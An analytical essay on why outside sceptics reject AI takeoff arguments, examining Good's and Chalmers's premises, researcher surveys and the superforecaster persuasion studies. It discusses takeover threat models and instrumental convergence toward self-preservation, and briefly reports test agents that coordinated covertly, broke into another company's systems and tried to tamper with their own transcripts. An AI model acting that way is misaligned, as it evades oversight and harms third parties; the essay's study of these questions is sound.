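# Disbelief in AI Takeoff Arguments and the Credibility of Outside Sceptics

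## The argument for an AI takeoff and the people who dispute it

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is fast or slow depending on its length. The main reason to expect a fast one is that AI systems may become able to design better AI systems, with each new system helping to design the next. A takeoff of this kind is called an intelligence explosion, and "singularity" is an older, looser name for it and its consequences.

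The argument for an AI takeoff has had able defenders since the 1960s, but many informed people who encounter it do not believe it. Academics largely ignored it, as the philosopher David Chalmers noted in *The Singularity* (2010), perhaps because it seemed so speculative. Some people who work on the argument also think outsiders have raised few serious objections. This leaves the questions of why so many people disbelieve the argument and how much their objections are worth, given that people can reject a sound argument for poor reasons or an unsound one without being able to say why.

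In the well-documented disputes, the objectors include machine-learning researchers, forecasters, philosophers and writers. Their reasons range from a general distrust of long abstract arguments to calculations about the returns to research. Some of their objections can be tested, such as forecasts with dates, but evidence may never settle an objection based on a view about the nature of intelligence.

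### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

Irving John Good, a British mathematician and wartime codebreaker who had worked with Alan Turing, gave the argument its standard form. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; often dated 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would be "left far behind". Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. No one did, but his argument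 does not depend on the date.

Chalmers took this short passage apart to see what it assumes. In Chalmers's terms, AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
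3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. In 2010, Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

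Chalmers offers two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to copy its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers who have it should manage it faster. Premise 2 relies on the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve. Biological reproduction is not extendible because, as Chalmers observes, better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. A learning algorithm probably is extendible, so whoever reaches AI by machine learning should be able to go on to AI+.

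Premise 3 comes from Good, and Chalmers turns it into a proof by induction. The proof assumes that the first AI+ exceeds its creator by some ratio, and that every system can build a successor that exceeds it by at least the same ratio. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach AI++. Chalmers considers it the most promising place to resist the argument, and it is the target of the objection from diminishing returns.

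Another objection is that intelligence is not a single thing, so there is nothing to explode. Chalmers shows that the argument can be made without the word "intelligence". It needs some capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, where better programmers can build still better programmers. Increasing that capacity must also increase others that people care about, such as the ability to do science, and someone, human or machine, must keep using it. A critic can deny any of these conditions. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people or machines would choose not to build the next system.

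### Possibility, speed and danger

Premise 1 is mainly a claim about possibility, with a very loose date attached. Premises 2 and 3 each join a claim about possibility (machines can go further) to a claim about speed (they will do so soon). The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Chalmers's induction concludes that there will be AI++ but gives no date, and to get "soon after" Chalmers has to add that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than a brain. Someone could accept every step of the induction and still expect the process to take centuries.

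None of the four lines is about danger. Chalmers treats that subject separately, and lists the cure of all known diseases alongside the end of the human race as things an intelligence explosion might bring. To get from AI++ to alarm, one needs a further premise, roughly this:

5. Unless people find a way to give AI++ suitable goals, or to control it, it will probably do them grave harm.

People often support premise 5 with instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with different final goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Fisher and Severini (2025) point out in *Making AI Inevitable* that public debate tends to skip straight to this stage. The question of whether advanced AI will transform society comes logically before the question of whether the change will be good or bad, but the dispute over it is less visible.

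Sceptics usually deny one of these claims, but listeners often think they deny them all. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a list of objections and replies from the web forum LessWrong, shows how much the objections differ. The philosopher John Searle held that running a program is never enough to give a machine a mind like ours. That sounds like a denial of premise 1, but Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. Jeff Hawkins, a computer entrepreneur who studies the brain, assumes that intelligent machines will exist but disputes the speed of takeoff, because the machines will need training in each field and training takes time. Separately, Hawkins rejects the danger because no machine will wake up wanting to enslave its creators. The physicist David Deutsch doubts that any of this is important, since the world already contains billions of general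 intelligences. The economist Robin Hanson compares minds to cities, which improve gradually because they have so many interlocking parts.

Answering Searle's objection does not answer Hanson's. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence and disputes only how fast they would improve. Even a good argument that takeoff would be slow does not show that it would be safe. One commenter on the LessWrong list argues, against the forum's own habits, that if human values lose their influence over the future gradually, the loss could be just as permanent.

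### Three kinds of people

The word "outsider" covers people whose disbelief has very different value as evidence. Insiders are people who have spent a long time working on the takeoff arguments, whatever they concluded, and some of them reject those arguments. Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, are both insiders. They debated the subject at book length, with Hanson doubting the case for a sudden takeoff and Yudkowsky defending it.

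Many AI researchers have never studied the argument for an AI takeoff. They know a great deal about how AI systems work but may know little about why anyone expects an intelligence explosion. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) observed that the people who saw no problem tended to work in AI, and quoted Oren Etzioni, then head of a large AI research institute, who spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with machine-learning training or experience how well they knew the central ideas. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name; among academics it was 70%. (Field's abstract reports that only 21% had heard of it, which seems inconsistent with the 37% who knew at least a little.) The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas.

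Field's data do not show that ignorance causes the lack of worry. Only about a tenth of the 1,090 people approached replied, and safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, most of them from a single fellowship programme. People who already worry about AI also read about it, which would produce the same pattern. The other respondents were not simply dismissive, since 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought those risks overstated. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reported that 3% of researchers were most worried about out-of-control AI, but that figure measures only which worry came first. Someone who put misuse at the top might still have thought a takeoff likely.

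Others who dispute the argument come from outside AI research, including economists, philosophers, forecasters and writers. Fisher and Severini give a reason for listening to them. They argue that the dispute depends on whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead one can sensibly predict, and what path technologies follow over the long run, and that knowledge of present AI systems settles none of these questions. That seems right for the first two but less convincing for the third, where measurements from inside AI research could matter a good deal.

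An outside sceptic is someone who doubts the takeoff argument and has not belonged to the group that works on it. Such a person can therefore be an expert in AI or have no technical training.

### How much disbelief should count

There are two broad ways to judge a claim like Good's. The inside view involves examining the claim's own details, as Chalmers does when he goes through the premises one at a time. The outside view involves looking at how similar claims have turned out. Thorstad gives the example of a famous 1960 model that extrapolated world population growth and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Chalmers also takes the outside view when he concedes that AI's long record of optimistic predictions followed by disappointment should lower one's confidence. The difficulty with the outside view is deciding which claims count as similar.

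Incredulity is the sense that a conclusion cannot be right, even though one has found no flaw in the argument for it. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019) gives the example of the simulation argument, on which we may well be living inside a computer simulation. The essay's author had never heard a coherent rebuttal of the argument, or met anyone who lived as though it were true.

The weight to give an outside expert's dismissal of the takeoff argument depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 in 100 outside experts would dismiss the argument if it were wrong, and that 60 in 100 would dismiss it even if it were right, because it sounds so strange. One expert's dismissal then has a ratio of 60 to 90, and should lower a person's probability that the argument is right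 from 50% to 40%.

The starting probability matters as much as the ratio. Thorstad holds that claims of sustained, accelerating growth are extraordinary, meaning they deserve a low probability before one looks at the evidence. If that probability is 1 in 100, the evidence has to be 99 times as likely under a takeoff as without one just to reach even odds. Much of what looks like incredulity may be a low starting probability that the sceptic has never written down. Nobody can defend a probability of exactly zero, though, since no evidence can shift it. Gizmodo reports that Good, a Bayesian statistician, gave even the existence of God a small positive probability for this reason.

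The last of these ideas is the selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people or arguments one sees are not a fair sample. Noosphere89 (2025), in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, quotes an example from Philip Trammell. People who find the opening arguments for an unusual claim weak stop reading, so those who reach the end are mostly believers, whether or not the claim is true. Suppose 1,000 people hear an argument in five steps, and at each step four in five accept it and the rest leave. About 328 remain. Two thirds of the audience have rejected the argument, but each of them left over a step that most of those who heard it accepted. To the people who remain, every sceptic looks mistaken. Selection can also remove believers from a group of forecasters, since a forecaster who becomes convinced of the danger may give up forecasting to work on it.

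### Explaining a belief and refuting it

Each side has explanations for why the other believes what it does. Fisher and Severini report that the investor Marc Andreessen calls the pessimists naive ideologues or self-interested opportunists, and that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton attributes his own worry to being "mildly depressed". Etzioni's "Frankenstein complex" is an explanation of the same kind. All of these could be accurate without affecting whether premise 3 is true. Rejecting a claim merely because of how people came to believe it is the genetic fallacy, and Yudkowsky's essay *The Genetic Fallacy* gives the practical rule that technical arguments, where they exist, take priority over psychoanalysing the people who make them.

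Maarten Boudry, a philosopher of science, argues in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) that the origin of a belief is irrelevant only when there is solid independent evidence for it. If someone has the proof that there is no largest prime number, it doesn't matter whether they were drunk when they learned it. But psychologists have shown that people using a Ouija board push the glass without noticing, which removes the reason for believing that spirits move it, even though it doesn't strictly disprove the spirits. The takeoff argument falls between these cases. Anyone can inspect its premises, but there is no proof of the most important one, so it is fair to ask how people came to believe or disbelieve the argument.

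Some causes of a belief also justify it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because one remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes and justifies the belief. A comment on the forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* attributes machine-learning researchers' doubts to a wariness of drawing strong conclusions from abstract theory where there is little directly relevant data. If abstract theory has a poor record in their field, that wariness is a reason for doubt as well as a cause of it, whereas fear of losing a research grant would only be a cause.

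An opinion that a person would have held whether or not the claim was true has a likelihood ratio of one, so it is not evidence either way. If sceptics scoff at an AI takeoff only because it sounds like science fiction, their scoffing is therefore not evidence against one. Showing this would not make a takeoff any more likely than it was before they spoke.

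## Machine-learning researchers: rules of thumb and 97 interviews

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked 25 AI researchers to consider the long-term effects of their work. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Oren Etzioni, the critic of the "Frankenstein complex", among the panel's members. They talked for months by email and telephone and met in California in February 2009. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, by the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and a large-scale loss of control.

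The chairs, Horvitz and Selman, gave almost no reasons. The panellists had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but the chairs did not record which step of the argument the panellists rejected. The group proposed telling the public about the "low likelihood" of radical outcomes, even though some panellists thought the term "intelligence explosion" needed a better definition. The closest the chairs came to giving a reason was to write that AI scientists openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

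In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist. By the time of the slides, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. Selman said this was mainly because machines had begun to see and hear after more than fifty years of attempts. Neural networks had succeeded after many researchers had moved away from them. None of this bears directly on premise 3, the step from AI+ to AI++, but learning that their field could move quickly was enough to change how the researchers felt about the whole argument. Their scepticism in 2009 therefore looks like a judgement about the pace of AI research at the time, which they knew well, and is weak evidence about the feedback loop.

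In 2026, Horvitz and a fellow panellist, Sheila McIlraith, put their names to a paper with a very different tone from the panel's. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) find preliminary evidence that one is possible and urge governments to prepare, but say that the productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the level needed to start one. So nothing has yet proved the 2009 panel wrong, and two of its 25 members cannot speak for the rest. But anyone the panel reassured in 2009 would have needed a new opinion within five years.

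### Krueger's eight rules of thumb

The panellists had at least looked at the argument. Many researchers never do, and in 2019 David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who worries about AI risk and has also remarked on the lack of good critics, suggested why. People use rules of thumb to decide which ideas deserve their time, and the case for an AI takeover (AI systems seizing control from people) fails at least eight of them:

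- Outsiders, not experts, are raising the alarm, such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking.
- Alarm about new technology has a poor record.
- Nobody has a concrete account of how the disaster would happen.
- The idea comes from science fiction.
- No one can test it.
- It is too extreme.
- It has no basis in personal experience, since the systems a researcher trains are "dumb as doorknobs".
- It is too far off for anyone to do useful work on it now.

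Krueger thinks researchers may be right to filter ideas like this. Examining an argument takes time, and a person who examines every argument with high enough stakes is easy to exploit. As an invented example, suppose a researcher encounters 50 alarming claims over a career, one of which is true, and each takes 20 hours to check properly. Checking them all would take 1,000 hours. Rules that reject 90% of the false claims, and have a 50% chance of rejecting the true one, would cut the expected time to about 108 hours.

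By the same figures, a rejection is only weak evidence that a claim is false. The researcher has saved almost 900 hours, but a claim that fails the rules only drops from a 2% chance of being true to about 1.1%. Krueger sensibly says that researchers shouldn't refuse to consider a well-made case from someone they respect, but that it is unclear whether they have any obligation to consider a few headlines about Musk.

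Some of the rules fail because their facts are wrong or out of date. Selman's slides suggest that warnings did come mostly from outsiders in 2009, but Krueger pointed out that this was no longer true by 2019. According to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. The rule about science fiction is also factually wrong, since the idea came from Good, a mathematician. Even if a screenwriter had thought of it first, screenwriters choose ideas because they entertain, which has little to do with whether they are true.

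The rules about past alarms and extreme claims are sounder, because they amount to a low starting probability. But the record they draw on can't include a catastrophe that left nobody to write it down, and where people heeded an alarm and took precautions, it is hard to tell afterwards whether the alarm was false. It is also fair to doubt a predicted disaster when there is little detail about how it would happen. But each detail that makes a scenario more vivid also makes it less probable, so someone can have good general grounds for expecting trouble without a convincing account of how it would happen.

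One commenter on Krueger's post distinguished two complaints about testing. The first is that it is hard to do good work on a problem when experiments can't show whether the work is succeeding, which had kept the commenter out of the field for years. The second is a stronger rule, that one should trust only what someone has verified, and it is useless for warnings that require a decision before they can be verified.

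Experience with today's systems is good evidence about those systems, but such experience did not prepare researchers for the success of neural networks. Whether the problem is too far off to worry about depends on how long the preparations take as well as on when dangerous systems arrive. Yampolskiy (2021) objects in *AI Risk Skepticism* that safety methods might take even longer to develop than the dangerous systems.

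The rules also overlap. Any claim about machines far beyond human ability will be extreme, remote from everyday experience, hard to test and attractive to novelists, so a researcher who counts eight failures is partly counting the same strangeness several times.

Krueger's list annoyed some of the people it was meant to help. A commenter who claimed to be among the more senior researchers in AI safety complained that Krueger had written some of the rules as deliberate caricatures, knowing that insiders were worried too. Another said that both sides could feel justified by the list, safety researchers because the objections look so bad and sceptics because they can see better versions of them. Krueger had explained that the descriptions were written from the viewpoint of someone with very little exposure to the subject, and a third commenter replied that many people do hold the crude versions.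 That is probably true, but the list is a poor guide to what better-informed sceptics think.

The editor of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, took the rules more seriously. Even after learning the arguments, the editor found six of the eight rules quite compelling, all except those about outsiders and science fiction, and became distinctly more sceptical because of them. By then the editor was using these six rules as outside-view evidence against the arguments, no longer as a reason to avoid reading them.

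### What 97 researchers said when someone asked them

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, putting the argument directly to people who might otherwise have ignored it. Gates picked 92 of them from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through informal recommendations. Gates and Maheen Shermohammed later tagged and counted the common answers in the transcripts.

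At some point in the conversation, 75% of the researchers said that humanity would eventually build advanced AI, which Gates described loosely as something that might replace people in all current jobs. Of these, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later still, while 28% were very unsure. Some people gave more than one answer. Another 22% of the researchers thought it would never happen, most often because they couldn't see how current progress would lead to it. The interviews took place about eight months before ChatGPT's release.

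Thirty people said at some point that advanced AI would not happen, but nine of them also gave a date for it. Four of the nine said more than 200 years, three said 50 to 200 years and two said less than 50. Gates and Shermohammed checked four of these transcripts and found that the date came later in the conversation, which suggests a change of mind. People pressed for a number may also give one out of politeness.

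Gates then presented two arguments about danger. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended. Opinion was divided, and the people who rejected it gave several reasons:

- Researchers would solve the problem in the normal course of development.
- Testing would catch faults before release.
- Designers would not choose a goal that caused the trouble.
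- Alignment need not be perfect.
- People have alignment problems too.

The second argument was that such systems will have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them off. The researchers were divided again, and their most common replies were that nobody would design a system with that incentive and that people or other AI systems would be watching.

Most of these replies are predictions about how careful developers will be. An incident in 2026 counts against them. Chan and colleagues describe how OpenAI ran security tests with roughly 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into another company's systems and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The designers had intended none of this. The incident shows that good intentions and testing are not enough to rule the problem out, though one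 incident doesn't show that oversight will fail when it matters most.

Both of Gates's arguments concern premise 5, the claim about danger, not a takeoff. The question about dates concerns premise 1. The core questions left out premise 3, so we can't tell from these interviews how many researchers disbelieved in an intelligence explosion.

Researchers who rejected the two arguments were less eminent on average, as measured by h-index (which combines publications and citations), and those at higher-ranked universities were more sympathetic to the arguments. Gates tested many such relationships without correcting for the number of tests, so some will have appeared by chance.

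Five or six months later Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Gates and Shermohammed admit several biases. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated whether they had changed their minds, which inflated the share who said yes (24 of 58). Gates was also less likely to ask people who rejected the arguments whether they would work on alignment, and 13 of 55 showed some interest. The 51% figure is also less reliable because Gates had presented the arguments as well as asking about their effect, there was no comparison group, and a yes-or-no answer about a lasting effect did not show which way people's beliefs had moved.

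### Whether knowledge persuades people

Field built on these interviews. Field took the commonest objections from 42 of Gates's transcripts, turned them into nine statements, and asked the people in the 2025 survey how far they agreed with each. Field also asked how well they knew four terms from AI safety. 47% knew the alignment problem well or fairly well. For scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, the figure was 23%, and for instrumental convergence it was 21%. (This explains the puzzling 21% in Field's abstract.)

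People who knew the terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. Yampolskiy made a similar complaint in 2021, comparing AI researchers who comment on safety to cement experts who comment on where to put the emergency exits. The comparison has some force for premise 5 but much less for premise 3, which is about how AI research progresses, a subject AI researchers know firsthand.

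The link is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Much of the correlation could come from the few safety researchers in the sample, who knew the terms and rejected the statement far more firmly than anyone else.

One reading is that knowledge persuades people. Field tested whether teaching people would change their minds by randomly giving each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, and Field found no significant effect. This is only weak evidence against the reading, because a short excerpt teaches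 little and the sample was small. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the test could have detected only a large effect. Gates's long conversations seem to have had more effect, though it is hard to be sure without a comparison group.

The other reading is that people acquire the knowledge because they are already persuaded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience before an event at Harvard University. Their median probability of extinction or a similar disaster was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The two groups differed in other ways, and the question had changed slightly, but it is fairly clear that people who turn up to hear about AI risk tend to be worried already.

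Familiarity with the terms also partly reflects vocabulary. Of Field's participants, 51% agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control, though most were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the term for this idea. People worried about AI coined these terms, so a critic who had thought hard about the same ideas in other words would score badly. Sorting seems the likelier explanation for most of Field's pattern, though both may contribute, because sorting requires only habits that people plainly have and there is little evidence that knowledge persuades them.

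### Newer surveys

Researchers' opinions have moved since Gates's interviews. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for the research group AI Impacts. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives a median of 10% among 1,580 researchers. These researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. When AI Impacts asked instead about the automation of every occupation, the date for an even chance was 2098.

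About one in ten of the people invited took part, and sceptics may be staying away. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a member of the 2009 panel, declined the 2023 survey because so many of its questions took the "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that four differently worded questions about catastrophic outcomes produced similar answers. That addresses the wording, but not the missing opinions of people who never answered. On the other side, researchers at the leading AI companies, who are among the most likely to believe in a takeoff, are probably under-represented because they now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names.

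That last point comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), for which Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and asked about premise 3 directly. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves repeatedly, and 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Doubt about the speed was much more common, with 16 expressing some scepticism about explosive growth on technical grounds. The sample leans towards people interested in the subject, since 182 received invitations and some of the 25 had already published on it.

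Academics were more sceptical than company researchers, and both groups offered reasons for the difference. A professor called scepticism part of academic culture, where "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A doctoral student said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion risked looking like a crackpot. Sceptics answered that AI companies have investors to impress, and some company researchers acknowledged that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies. One former company researcher gave a better reason for believing, having watched objection after objection fail as the systems improved. In this case personal experience weakened scepticism, the opposite of its effect in Krueger's rule.

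These pressures make the bare opinion of either group weak evidence. An academic who expects ridicule for believing in a takeoff has a motive to express doubt whatever the truth is, and an employee of a company that is raising money has the opposite motive. The reasons they give are more useful. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected the second to be harder to automate. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a review of the technical literature, makes the same point about current systems and adds two other sceptical arguments, that systems trained only on their own output get worse and that limits on computing power may prevent runaway growth. Evidence can support or undermine each of these claims, unlike the 2009 panel's general unease.

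Flat denial has become rare in more recent polls, though these are small. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a survey of 103 AI researchers by the outlet Cybernews in October 2026. Of these, 26% thought AI systems could already improve themselves with little human help, and 3% thought they never would. Only 4% thought human-level AI impossible, though about half thought it would require a fundamental breakthrough. In Gates's interviews, 22% had said human-level AI would never happen, but the samples and definitions differ. Researchers remain far apart on the danger. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a Swedish newspaper's survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of human extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors put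 the risk at 60% to 80%, others called the evidence very weak, and a third group said that nobody knew enough to give a number.

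## Superforecasters and AI-risk specialists: eight weeks of argument without agreement

Surveys and interviews show that informed people disagree about AI, but not whether they would still disagree after studying each other's arguments. To find out, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that studies prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people estimated the chances of human extinction and lesser catastrophes from AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other causes. Some were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts of world events. Others were specialists, including AI researchers and people who study extinction risks for a living. Participants worked together, and FRI gave them an incentive to share persuasive arguments.

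*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the median AI specialist in the tournament put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The specialists gave higher probabilities for every cause of extinction, but the difference was much larger for AI. Neither group persuaded the other much. Their forecasts of near-term progress were closer. The specialists expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters expected it in 2035, both of which proved too late.

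Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never absorbed the arguments. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote that many participants had hardly encountered the case for AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was probably too little. To test this, FRI ran a second study in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree to describe each other's views fairly and to say in advance what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the work in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). The journal version changed the subtitle's description of adversarial collaboration from its "potential and pitfalls" to its "limits".

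### Who took part, and how far they moved

FRI chose 11 sceptics who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament and had stood out for their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder that paid for the study, recommended or approved the specialists in this group. The staff also suggested reading for the sceptics, including a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders.

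The concerned group were therefore capable advocates rather than a representative sample of specialists. The sceptics had already taken part in one persuasion tournament without being persuaded, and anyone who had moved to a higher estimate during it was ineligible. So the study is a good test of whether strong advocates can persuade firm sceptics, but it can't show how an ordinary doubter would respond. The funder helped choose the reading and the advocates, which should, if anything, have made the sceptics easier to persuade.

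The participants each spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project over eight weeks. The median was 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned group. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. On these calls they had to summarise the other person's view before looking for cruxes. Most of the sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI-risk experts.

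The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept either the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%.

Even this small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' median forecast rose slightly while their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so it is unclear whether they moved towards the concerned group at all.

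The sceptics' explanations suggest that they held their figures loosely. One doubled a forecast because most other people's were higher. Another, who had started at one in a hundred million, said on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance of changing that forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. The participant then realised that this made the present forecast too low and multiplied it by ten, and later raised it again "with frankly very little in the way of logic". The sceptics seem to have used both one in a hundred million and one in a million, a hundredfold difference, to express much the same feeling that the event will not happen.

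One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study criticised its definition of catastrophe, estimating that it covered only about a quarter of the catastrophes one should expect from an AI takeover. The commenter's reason was that AI systems might seize power and control nearly all resources while the economy grew and many people stayed alive. FRI replied that its advisers from the concerned group had accepted the definition. It had also asked about the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the medians were 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics. Most of the gap between the groups therefore remains when the death toll is less extreme, though this second question also excludes a takeover in which few people die.

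### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. One was that the two sides had not engaged with each other, or that the participants were poorly chosen. At the end of the study, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and each group's summary of its opponents' arguments mostly matched the opponents' own. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics doubted long arguments without evidence and thought killing everyone would be very hard. The sceptics knew that the concerned participants thought alignment was hard and expected competition to make developers careless. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the other group.

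Another commenter noticed one mismatch. The concerned group's list began with the claim that many things must go right for humanity to survive, but the sceptics' summary of that group's case left it out. This may be the most important claim on the list, because it reverses the sceptics' favourite argument.

Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against this explanation "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, since someone can repeat an argument accurately without seeing why others find it convincing. But unfamiliarity with the safety literature, which Field's survey had suggested might cause scepticism, can't explain the views of sceptics who had spent 80 hours on the subject and could state the other side's case.

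Adversarial collaborations also commonly end without agreement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars in these projects can often run an experiment together, whereas FRI's participants were arguing about the year 2100 and had almost nothing new to examine except each other's reasoning.

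### How to score a crux

A second explanation was that the two sides expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, some event in the next few years should bring them together. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's mind about a larger question. The participants and FRI came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising ones. Rosenberg and colleagues measured how good each crux was in two ways.

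The first measure, the value of information, is how much one person expects to learn from the answer. Call the crux C and the catastrophe U. The formula is:

Value of information = P(C) × D[P(U if C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U if not C), P(U)]

D is the distance between a person's new probability, p, and their old one, q. It is a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D[p, q] = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

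In the worked example, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and would raise her estimate to 28% if it did. To be consistent, she must lower her estimate to 15.7% if it doesn't, because 35% of 28% plus 65% of 15.7% comes to 20%. With logarithms to base 10, the distances are about 0.0080 for a yes and 0.0027 for a no, and their weighted average is 0.0045. A question whose answer established for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would score 0.217, so this crux scores about 2% as much, which is similar to the concerned group's best cruxes for 2030.

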